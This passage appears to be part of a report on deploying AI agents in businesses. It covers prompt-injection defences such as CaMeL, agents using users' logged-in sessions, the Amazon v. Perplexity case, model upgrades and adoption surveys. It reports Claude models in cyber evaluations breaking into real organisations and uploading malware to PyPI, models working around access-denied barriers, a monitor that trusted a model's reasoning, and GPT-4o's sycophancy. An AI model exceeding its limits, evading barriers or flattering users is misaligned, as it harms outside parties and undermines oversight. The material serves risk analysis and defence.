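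4. Before each action, the interpreter applies the firm's rules. One rule might forbid payments to an account number that came from an email.

A planted instruction could still make the second model return a wrong amount, but it couldn't add a step to the program. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises the original results as showing that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in a standard test and performed tasks about as well as an undefended agent.

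Peters-Gill and colleagues later tested CaMeL on teams in which one agent assigns work to others. Averaged over five models, it cut the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. In every attack that still worked, one agent had copied outside text into its instructions to another. A revised version that passes instructions and data separately stopped all of these remaining attacks.

On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, the original design lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. Most failures occurred because the planner had to write the whole program before seeing any data, so the agent couldn't add a step in response to a result. Somebody also had to document the format of every tool's output in advance. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the completion rate fell by 13.4 points, so this drop seems to shrink as models get better at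 planning.

Whether the wholesaler should use CaMeL depends on how well its model resists attacks without it. If CaMeL made the agent fail on 13.4% more invoices, the clerk would enter another 268 a month by hand, at a cost of about $670. With two attacks a month and a loss of $50,000 from each success, CaMeL would pay for itself if more than about 0.7% of attacks would otherwise succeed. It would be worth using with a model that followed 3.7% of attacks, but not with one that followed 0.2%, unless the firm's insurer required it. The number of additional failures would probably be smaller than this estimate, because invoices are more predictable than most professional tasks.

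Separating plans from data is much harder for an agent that works through the screen, because it normally chooses each click based on what the screen currently shows. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote instructions for every situation it could predict, such as a cookie notice covering the page. Each plan had about 40 branches, compared with about four for tasks done through defined tools. These agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld.

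They could also still be deceived. A fake cookie notice could lead the agent down a branch that the planner had written for real ones. Rules about which actions the agent may take offer little protection here, because a click at a given point might close a notice or send a payment, whereas a request to create a bill has only one meaning. Having the agent work through the screen saves the wholesaler the cost of a connector, but it makes the agent's permissions harder to limit.

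Some cheaper defences also reduce the share of tasks an agent completes. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested several on GPT-4o, an older model. Under attack, the undefended agent completed 60.9% of its tasks. A detector that screened for injections reduced this to 32.0%, while repeating the user's request raised it to 69.9%.

### Tests that reached real companies

Permissions also matter when nobody is attacking the agent. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its records of 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). A later search found a fourth incident.

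All four happened during exercises that required a model to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the exercises had left the connection open.

In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 used the connection to attack a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, obtaining passwords and access to a database. It continued after identifying the company as real. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it found that the system had nothing to do with the exercise.

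In the most elaborate case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, and it tried to get a phone number to register one. It looked for a free number, then for money to buy one, and finally found an email service that didn't require a phone number. Fifteen real systems ran the software within about an hour, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

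With the same configuration error and open connection, a weaker model would probably have stopped at the phone number, and Anthropic might never have had to notify anyone. The break-ins mostly relied on basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. The models added persistence, over runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

The clean-up also took a lot of work. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests, widened its search to about 481 million records, and gave METR access for an independent investigation. OpenAI restarted a large training run in late August only after new security requirements were in place. It also isolated GPT-6 Astra and similar models more strictly and began monitoring all their tool use.

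Anthropic first called its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but it revised that view in September. Mythos 5 had dismissed strong evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers replayed the run with clearer evidence, it usually carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

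These conditions were unusual because the models had orders to break into something and Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that its products include. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

The incidents suggest that written instructions are not a dependable way to limit the wholesaler's agent. Giving the agent an account that can't edit bank details is safer than telling it not to edit them. Monitoring can also fail. Anthropic found that its new live monitors would reliably have blocked the behaviour, but a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it took the reasoning as evidence that everything was simulated.

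### More resistance, more reach

Newer models also respect limits more often. When a task ran into a barrier such as an access-denied message, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of OpenAI's test runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) similarly describes that model as much less likely than recent ones to take actions that are hard to reverse. These improvements reduce how often an agent goes wrong, but the cost of each failure depends on what the agent can reach and how much it can do there:

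$$\text{expected loss}=\text{attacks}\times\text{success rate}\times\text{loss per success}$$

Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the attack success rate in Anthropic's browser test fell by a factor of 8.5. If the wholesaler upgraded and changed nothing else, its expected loss from attacks would fall by about the same factor. If it also let the agent release payments, and this raised the loss per successful attack 13-fold, as it did for ordinary mistakes in the earlier example, the expected loss would be about 50% higher than before the upgrade.

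The calculation also leaves out that a more capable agent can find unplanned uses for its access, as Mythos 5 did. The loss per success may therefore grow even if the agent's permissions stay the same, which would make unused rights more expensive to leave in place. The wholesaler can remove the most dangerous one, the right to release payments, at almost no cost because the finance manager already releases them.

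## Agents acting inside a user's logged-in session

The wholesaler can withhold a right from its agent only if the bank and the accounting program can tell the agent from the person it works for. The bank and the program usually can't do this when the agent works in that person's browser.

### How an agent inherits a session

When the clerk signs in to the bank's website with a password and a code from a phone, the site sends the browser a session token, a long random string. The browser attaches this token to every later request. Each time, the site looks up the token, finds that it belongs to the clerk, and applies the clerk's rights without checking who is at the keyboard.

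When an agent clicks a button in a user's logged-in browser, the browser sends the same request with the same token as when the user clicks it, so the agent has all the user's rights. An agent that controls the whole desktop can also use the mailbox, the accounts and anything else the user has open. Nobody has to grant the agent access, so it can start work within minutes.

With delegated access, the agent has an identity of its own. This usually relies on OAuth, a standard for giving one program limited access to another, which MCP also uses. For the accounting program, it would work like this:

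1. The agent requests specific rights, such as reading supplier records and creating draft bills.
2. The accounting program shows the list to the clerk or an administrator on its own sign-in page. The agent never receives a password.
3. If the person agrees, the program gives the agent its own token, tied to those rights and an expiry time.
4. The program checks every request against the token and logs it under the agent's name.

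| | Clerk's session | Agent's own token |
|---|---|---|
| Name in the log | The clerk | The agent, acting for the clerk |
| Rights | Everything the clerk can do | The rights on the approved list |
| End of access | When the session ends | When the token expires |
| Stopping the agent early | Close the agent or end the clerk's session | Cancel the token while the clerk keeps working |

Delegated access is only as narrow as the program allows. If an accounting program has a single permission for both drafting and approving bills, an agent given that permission can do both.

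### Controls designed for people

Many of a company's controls depend on a signed-in user being a person. When a clerk signs in at nine o'clock, the sign-in check is good evidence that the clerk was there then, but not that the clerk, rather than an agent, entered an invoice at ten. Role-based access gives everyone in the same job the same rights. Firms can grant broad rights with little risk when the user is a clerk, who never tries most of them, but an agent looking for a way around an obstacle might.

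Data-loss rules are meant to stop staff from sending confidential information out of the firm, but some browser agents send information out as part of their normal work. The Assistant, an agent in the Comet browser from the AI start-up Perplexity, sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions. If a screenshot shows a supplier's bank details, those details leave the firm even though no employee sent them. A proposed class action also alleges that Comet kept collecting the addresses of sites users visited even after they turned that tracking off, according to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*.

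Audit trails have a similar weakness. Security Boulevard's *Beyond Chatbots* (2025) asks how investigators can tell whether a user or the user's agent took an action when both use the same credentials. At the wholesaler, the log would show the clerk's name in either case.

Separation of duties is the rule that nobody approves a payment they entered. Normally, the clerk enters the bills and sets up the payments, and the finance manager approves them. Suppose the clerk goes on holiday and the manager's account temporarily gets the clerk's rights. The manager asks a browser agent to clear the outstanding invoices. The agent misreads $4,800 as $48,000, enters the bill and approves the payment within a few minutes. The software accepts each step because the manager's account has both rights, and the log records both actions as the manager's.

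A manager doing both jobs by hand would at least have seen the amount twice. Giving the two jobs to separate people doesn't fully solve the problem either if each uses an agent. The software would record two users, which would satisfy the rule, but two agents running the same model could make the same mistake. If agents had their own identities, the wholesaler could set the software to block every agent account from approving payments.

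### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

A website's owner may object to an agent even when the user has invited it. The leading case in the United States concerns Perplexity's Comet Assistant, which can shop on Amazon from a customer's own account. According to the federal appeals court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026), Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release in 2025 that Perplexity's AI products could not enter its store, and repeated this after the Assistant had begun shopping there.

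Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and keep to the public parts of the site, according to *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon* (2026), by the law firm Cooley. Browsers normally send each site a line of text naming the browser, and Perplexity chose not to identify its agent there. Amazon's complaint, which the blog Educated Guesswork quotes, alleges that the text named Google Chrome instead. Amazon said it couldn't distinguish the agent from a human customer.

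In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. To win under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorisation, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

Perplexity argued that its customers were the ones accessing Amazon. Comet runs on the customer's computer, and Perplexity said the Assistant had no intent beyond the customer's instructions. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. It also said that login details stay on the customer's device (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*, 2025). Perplexity accused Amazon of protecting its advertising, because agents "don't have eyeballs" to see it (The Indian Express, *Amazon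 loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*). Amazon also has a commercial interest in the outcome because it offers its own shopping agents.

Amazon argued that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. It said the Assistant acts autonomously on instructions from Perplexity's servers, so the access is Perplexity's. It relied on a 2016 decision against Power Ventures, a company that had sent promotional messages through Facebook with users' consent. The court held the company liable for continuing after Facebook told it to stop.

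In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary ban while the case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. The appeals court put the ban on hold, then overturned it on 4 August.

Judge Milan Smith, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that the law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or a company, and that the Assistant is only a tool. The court had to decide whether Perplexity had used this tool to enter Amazon's computers. Smith drew on the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026), in which a digital rights group and its allies explained that only the customer's browser communicates with Amazon's servers. The court concluded that the customer accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help.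 Smith added that Amazon's reading of the law could expose customers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity.

Amazon also had little evidence of harm. Only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

The court decided the appeal on the question of access, so it did not rule on whether a customer's consent can override a site's refusal. It also left open whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant closely enough to count as entering Amazon's computers. Smith noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

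MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that in September the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop Perplexity's shopping agent. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and Amazon's terms. In the complaint, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers.

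The case is still undecided. In May, Chesney set the trial for 27 September 2027 (Miller, 2026, *Amazon-Perplexity AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date*). On 1 December, a judge removed parts of the amended lawsuit but let Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

Amazon blocked another agent, Meta's assistant Muse, without waiting for a verdict. When Meta launched Muse in September 2026, people could immediately use it to shop on Amazon. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking the agent that month. Constantin reports that Amazon alleged Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. Muse could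 start shopping on Amazon without an integration, but no agreement guaranteed its continued access.

The August ruling is less reassuring for the wholesaler than for Perplexity. If the user is the one who accesses a website, the wholesaler has to make sure its agent follows the bank's terms, and the bank can block the agent however a court rules on hacking.

### Bans and unapproved use

Employers have to decide whether to allow such agents in their systems. In December 2025, the advisory firm Gartner said that companies "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", as TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers* reports. Its reasons include prompt injection, stolen credentials and expensive purchasing mistakes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*. Gartner also warned that employees might have the browser complete their cybersecurity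 training for them.

Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) calls a ban futile because the technology has already spread throughout companies. Unapproved use is hard to measure because an agent in an employee's session leaves much the same records as the employee. A firm can count the AI browsers on its own computers, but not those on employees' home computers. Employees also have a strong incentive to ignore a ban if they can start using an agent in minutes but would wait months for an approved one.

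Employers can restrict an agent to approved websites instead of banning it completely. OpenAI allows this with GPT-6 Astra. But an agent that works in an employee's session still has all the employee's permissions on each approved site.

### Giving agents their own identities

Standards bodies are working on ways to separate agents from their users. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used sign-in standard, published *Identity Management for Agentic AI* in October 2025. The paper describes existing tools for securing today's agents and sets out the identity problems that more autonomous agents will create.

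In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) suggests ways to distinguish agents from people, link each agent to the person it acts for, and log the agent's actions under its own identity. Among other questions, it asks the public how to apply least privilege to an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need.

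*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST received more than 600 formal responses. NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, shows that by late 2026 the agency had published a summary of the responses and was still inviting comments. At METR's latest doubling rate, AI time horizons would have grown more than fivefold between February and November (2^(9/3.6) ≈ 5.7).

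Companies that sell sign-in systems have moved faster. In 2025, Microsoft announced Entra Agent ID, which gives agents their own entries in a company's directory of users. Okta announced Cross App Access, which lets a company's IT department control which programs an agent may connect to.

These efforts help most with software that a firm manages itself. NIST's project currently leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, and to the bank, the wholesaler's agent is one of these.

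### How much of the saving survives

An inherited session makes integration look free because nobody decides what the agent may do. The wholesaler's weekly bank payments give a rough idea of what deciding this would cost. Suppose the bank offers an API and lets customers add users with limited rights, and that setting up a separate identity for the agent and reviewing its rights costs $600 a year. At the prices Bechard and colleagues measured, 52 payment runs a year cost about $206 through the screen and $63 through an API, and a connector adds $5,000.

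The expected loss from attacks is $2,400 a year, assuming as before 24 attacks a year, a 0.2% success rate and a $50,000 loss from each success. We assume that a limited account, which can pay only suppliers on an approved list, prevents 90% of this loss.

| Yearly cost | Screen, clerk's session | Screen, agent's own account | Connector, agent's own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model | $206 | $206 | $63 |
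| Connector | $0 | $0 | $5,000 |
| Agent's identity | $0 | $600 | $600 |
| Expected loss from attacks | $2,400 | $240 | $240 |
| Total | $2,606 | $1,046 | $5,903 |

If attacks are left out, running the agent in the clerk's session costs $5,457 a year less than using the connector, and giving the agent its own account costs $4,857 less than the connector. The separate account keeps about 89% of the apparent saving because the agent can work through the screen just as well from there. Once expected losses are included, the separate account is the cheapest of the three options.

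The result depends heavily on the assumed $600. A firm that has to manage separate agent accounts in twenty programs might spend $12,000 a year on them, although a shared sign-in system would reduce this. Standards and more capable models could also make the setup cheaper.

The time saving is less certain. The agent can start in the clerk's session today, while setting up its own account might take a few days if the bank already offers limited logins. If the bank offers only full logins, the wholesaler has to keep the agent in the clerk's session or leave the payments to the clerk. If the bank's terms forbid agents, the wholesaler has to wait for the bank to change them, however capable its agent becomes.

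## Release records: how model upgrades pass through existing integrations

Once the bank, the auditor and the finance manager have accepted the wholesaler's agent, replacing the model inside it is a much smaller job. Each request the firm's software sends to an AI developer includes a model name, and an upgrade may only require changing that name, for example from "gpt-5.6-sol" to "gpt-6-astra". The connectors, the agent's credentials and the written freight rules stay as they are.

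The firm should still test the new model. Suppose it runs last year's 24,000 invoices through the new model, and the entries differ from the old model's for 1% of them. A clerk who spends two minutes on each of the 240 differences would need eight hours, at a cost of $240, whereas the first integration took months.

A sudden gain in capability can therefore reach workplaces through connections that firms built for weaker models, without the cheap first integration that Aschenbrenner's "sonic boom" relies on. The firms that did the tedious work early would then benefit first, and those that waited for a drop-in worker would still have to connect it.

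### Pinned versions and automatic updates

A pinned version has a name that always refers to the same model. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company doesn't change the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or the configuration behind a current model's name, and gives each new version a new name. An automatically updated name, or alias, points to the newest version. Google Cloud describes its aliases as a way to use the latest stable model without changing code.

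Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud, lets customers choose among three policies:

| Policy | When a new default version appears | When Microsoft retires the old version |
|---|---|---|
| Opt out of upgrades | Nothing changes | The firm's requests fail |
| Upgrade to each new default | The model changes automatically | The firm has already moved |
| Upgrade at expiry | Nothing changes | The model changes automatically |

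Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice before it changes the default, and keeps the previous major version available until its retirement date.

A firm that specifies an exact model may still be moved to another. Google (2026) made Gemini 3.7 Flash generally available on 13 August. Eight weeks later, it deprecated the model and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Behaviour can also change while the name and the weights stay the same, because developers update the safety filters and other software around a model. On 25 September, OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) announced a fix for a bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, both released three days earlier, worse at understanding images. OpenAI advised customers who send images to run their tests again.

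### How soon new models reach existing products

GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant used in many code editors, shows how short the delay can be:

| Model | Release through OpenAI's API | Arrival in GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 9 July |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 4 September |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September 2026 | By 30 September |

GitHub gradually added GPT-5.6 to the menu where programmers choose a model (GitHub, 2026). It later rolled out GPT-6 Astra, also gradually, in ten places, including its website, its phone apps and editors from other companies. In September, it added Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. Office software moved at a similar speed. Microsoft's announcement *Available today* covers GPT-6 Astra's arrival in the company's Copilot assistant and Foundry cloud platform. Microsoft owns GitHub and works closely with OpenAI, so these products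 probably received new models sooner than most.

Google has also shortened the delay between releasing a model and pointing its "latest" aliases to it. It launched Gemini 3 Pro in preview on 18 November 2025 and Gemini 3 Flash on 17 December, but didn't update the aliases until 21 January 2026, nine and five weeks later. In May, it moved the Flash alias to Gemini 3.5 Flash on the day of release. Every program that used the alias then switched to the new model, even if the firm using the program hadn't noticed the announcement.

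People don't always use a new model when it becomes available, as the early "thinking" models in ChatGPT showed. Costa (2026), in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, cites a survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, in which 66% of company teams had upgraded to a newer model from an existing supplier within a year. Only 11% had changed supplier, so at least 23% had done neither. The survey doesn't show how soon after a release the teams upgraded.

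A firm can make it easier to change models later by putting its own software between its staff and the models. Costa describes a portal that JPMorgan built for more than 200,000 employees so that the bank could switch between outside models. Changing a model there could affect all of them without anyone installing anything. A firm does this software work once, but it still needs a separate security review and data agreement for each additional supplier.

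Customers who use a shared marketplace of models, such as OpenRouter, can switch suppliers more freely. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, reports that in August 2026 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, received 60% of American requests on OpenRouter, measured in tokens (the units of text that models process). Most of these models were Chinese. The figure is a poor guide to companies in general, because OpenRouter is built to send requests to different models and its customers are unusually ready to switch.

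### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The fastest route is a product that the developer runs itself, because no customer has to do anything. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, behaviour that AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline:

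1. On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began releasing the update, and it finished on Friday.
2. By Sunday, the company could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. That night, it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model.
3. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that free users got the old version back first. OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Not all of them would have used the new version during those few days, but OpenAI had changed the behaviour of a product that large in about two days. Firms that called a pinned version of GPT-4o through the API should still have got the old behaviour.

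The update had done well in OpenAI's automatic evaluations, and users in a small trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test specifically for sycophancy and trusted the positive results. It had also trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. A larger trial that also measured user approval might have made OpenAI more confident in the update.

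Other faults are simply too rare for a small trial. If a fault occurs in a share *f* of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent conversations is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

A trial of 300,000 conversations has about a 26% chance of including a fault that occurs once in a million conversations. If 500 million people then have one conversation each, about 500 will encounter it. The developer can reduce the damage by expanding access in steps and watching for problems, but only if it recognises the fault.

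After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would treat problems with reliability, deception and personality as reasons to stop a release, even when user trials looked good. It also planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some models first.

### What breaks when a firm changes the name

A better average score can hide tasks on which the new model does worse. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested successive OpenAI models on 900 questions, changing only the model name. They asked each model every question 50 times and counted a question as reliably better or worse if the success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant.

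| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

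Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests on which the models were inconsistent, so a routine job such as entering invoices would probably change less. The loss in following instructions came mostly from format. When the scoring ignored small differences in layout, GPT-5.6 Sol's loss shrank from 3.9 points to 0.04. An accounting program that expects an exact format may still reject an entry over differences a clerk would hardly notice.

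Going back to the old model isn't always safe either. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), which tested models' judgements of search results, found that reverting a successful upgrade could lose more correct answers than the upgrade had.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found similar format problems across versions of Claude. One model wrote JavaScript instead of the Python the researchers had requested, and another wrapped its results in extra data. A function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next day. The researchers suspected an unannounced change in the infrastructure, but model output also varies from run to run, and the test was small and manual.

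Some upgrades require new code. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept several settings that control how a model chooses its words. Developers whose agents use tools through OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface also have to move those agents to a newer interface. On 17 September, Google released a new version of its Antigravity agent that changed the names and formats of several built-in tools. Customers who ran those tools on their own computers had 18 days to adapt before the old version shut down. A capable model could probably do most of this rewriting, since the old and new formats are both documented.

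A firm may also need to revise the instructions it has written for its model. According to *Prompt Migration* (2025), the software company Tursio took a couple of months to move to a new model the first time. After it had built a set of tests and a guide to rewriting instructions, a move took a couple of weeks. Some of the work done for the first upgrade therefore shortened later ones.

A model upgrade can break a complex product in more places than a simple one. *AI Assurance* (2026) describes applications that call a model separately to check a question for safety, classify it, reword it, answer it and format the answer. If an upgrade had an independent 5% chance of breaking each of these five steps, the chance of it breaking at least one would be about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵).

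### Why firms stay on old versions

Many firms avoid this work until the supplier forces them to do it. In *Action Required* (2026), the software company Kore.ai told customers that Microsoft would retire the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o at the end of March. Some customers were still using them, and one suggested replacement was another GPT-4o version, from November 2024. Google has kept its Gemini 2.5 models running for existing users while directing new projects to later ones. By contrast, GitHub's *GPT-4.1 deprecated* (2026) announced that model's removal from all Copilot products on 1 June.

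Firms that rely on an alias face a different problem, because they may not know which model it refers to. In *Gemini-flash-latest on Vertex AI*, a team running a vehicle-search assistant complained that it couldn't find out. The team liked the model's work and reported worse quality from a named preview version, so it had no obvious way to pin the behaviour it wanted.

Formal approval can take up much of the time a model version is available. *AI Assurance* says that suppliers retire versions within 12 to 18 months of general release. If an auditor or regulator approves only a specific version and takes nine months, a firm that applies on release day can use that version for three to nine months. A more capable successor doesn't shorten this process unless the approval covers future versions that pass an agreed set of tests.

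The highest estimate of switching costs comes from reactions to Chinese models. In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) writes that two US House committees warned in a report that removing such models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In the report's foreword, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) draw that lesson from telecommunications equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace. They write that replacing AI models "can take months of work", and that tracing adapted versions of a model is far harder than locating a piece of equipment, because companies can rename a downloaded model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

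The food delivery company DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The company had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models. To switch models, firms that have trained one further on their own data would also have to repeat that training. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

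The running cost may discourage switching more than the engineering work does. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. At that ratio, a firm that spends $10,000 a month on a Chinese model would pay $300,000 a month for the same number of tokens.

### Better work on old tasks, and new tasks

AI developers can use a new model in their own work before customers can buy it. OpenAI's experts spend considerable time with each new ChatGPT model before launch. Its research agents already write code and monitor training runs, so the connections these agents need exist when a new model is ready. One of the Claude models that broke into real organisations during Anthropic's tests was an internal research model. A sudden gain in capability would therefore probably affect AI research before outside firms could test the model.

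For customers, the delay depends on whether the new model does an existing task better or takes on a new one. In the earlier example, checks and missed errors cost the wholesaler $2,300 a month with the old model. Suppose an upgrade cuts the invoice agent's mistakes by 90%. If the clerk still checks every entry, the monthly cost falls to $2,030 as soon as the firm changes the model name. Most of the saving, another $1,730 a month, comes only when the clerk stops checking. Proving that this is safe takes about 450 checks, or a week of invoices.

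If the new model can also negotiate with suppliers, the firm has to do more than change the model name to benefit. The finance manager has to decide what the agent may agree to and allow it to send emails. Access to some new models is also restricted. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Rosalind, a biology model, only to organisations approved for its research programme.

Getting permissions delays a new task only if the agent doesn't already have them. An agent working in the clerk's logged-in session may already have permission to email suppliers and edit their bank details, though the old model never did either well. An upgrade could make it able to do both well on the same day, without anyone deciding that it should do them. The wholesaler can avoid this by giving the agent a limited account before the upgrade.

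Software may also take over some decisions about access. OpenAI's service for building agents leaves website approvals and sign-in to the customer's own application. But since 30 October, eligible customers have been able to let a model approve or refuse some requests to use tools or gain permissions. This could remove much of the wait for routine requests, though a manager still has to decide which requests the model may approve.

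The developer's own testing matters most where customers can't test a new model before it replaces the old one. A firm that pins its model version can run past invoices through the new model and keep the old model if the results are worse. A firm that uses an alias may discover the change only from its results, so its main protection beforehand is the developer's tests and staged release. OpenAI advises customers to use a named model for production and *Chat Latest*, its alias for the model in ChatGPT, to try out improvements.

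## Surveys and field reports from firms

A firm can upgrade to a newer model by changing the model name only if it has already connected a model to its own systems. Official surveys measure how many firms use AI at all, but not how many have connected it in this way.

The US Census Bureau surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks. In the survey that ended on 1 November 2026, 25.0% had used AI in the previous two weeks, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which collects the Bureau's figures. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) puts the share in the European Union at 20% in 2025. Germany's statistics office, Destatis, reports in *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) that use rose from 26% of firms in 2025 to 37% in 2026. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) found an even higher share when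 they surveyed executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

| Source | Who answered | What counts as use | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | Businesses with at least one employee | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 25% |
| Eurostat | EU firms, 2025 | AI technologies | 20% |
| Destatis | German firms with 10 or more staff, 2026 | AI technologies | 37% |
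| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 senior executives | The firm actively uses AI | 69% |

Firm size probably explains part of the gap. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI, but that those firms employed 32% of workers. Their data came from more detailed questions that the Census Bureau asked last winter. Only about 10% of the businesses responded. With about 117,000 answers, chance errors are small, but firms that didn't respond may use AI more or less than those that did.

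### A change of wording

Until November 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and then changed this to "in any of its business functions". A wholesaler whose clerk used a chatbot to write to suppliers might reasonably have answered no to the first question and yes to the second. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, compared the results for firms with at least 250 employees. About 12% said yes in September 2025 under the old wording. Under the new wording, about 30% said yes in February 2026 and about 40% in October.

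Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated from responses to the old question that the employment-weighted share using AI had fallen by a percentage point, to 11%. The later rise doesn't prove that estimate wrong, because firms may have used AI more in their offices while using it less in production.

In October 2026, after an executive order, the Bureau changed the question again to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The share went from 24.6% to 24.2% and then to 25.0%, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many respondents.

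### How fast adoption is rising

Each business answers the Census survey once every twelve weeks, so an average of six surveys covers the whole sample once. The figures that Kent Applied collected give four such averages under the same wording:

| Surveys ending between | Average share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2025 and 25 January 2026 | 17.9% |
| 8 February and 19 April 2026 | 18.9% |
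| 3 May and 12 July 2026 | 20.8% |
| 26 July and 4 October 2026 | 23.3% |

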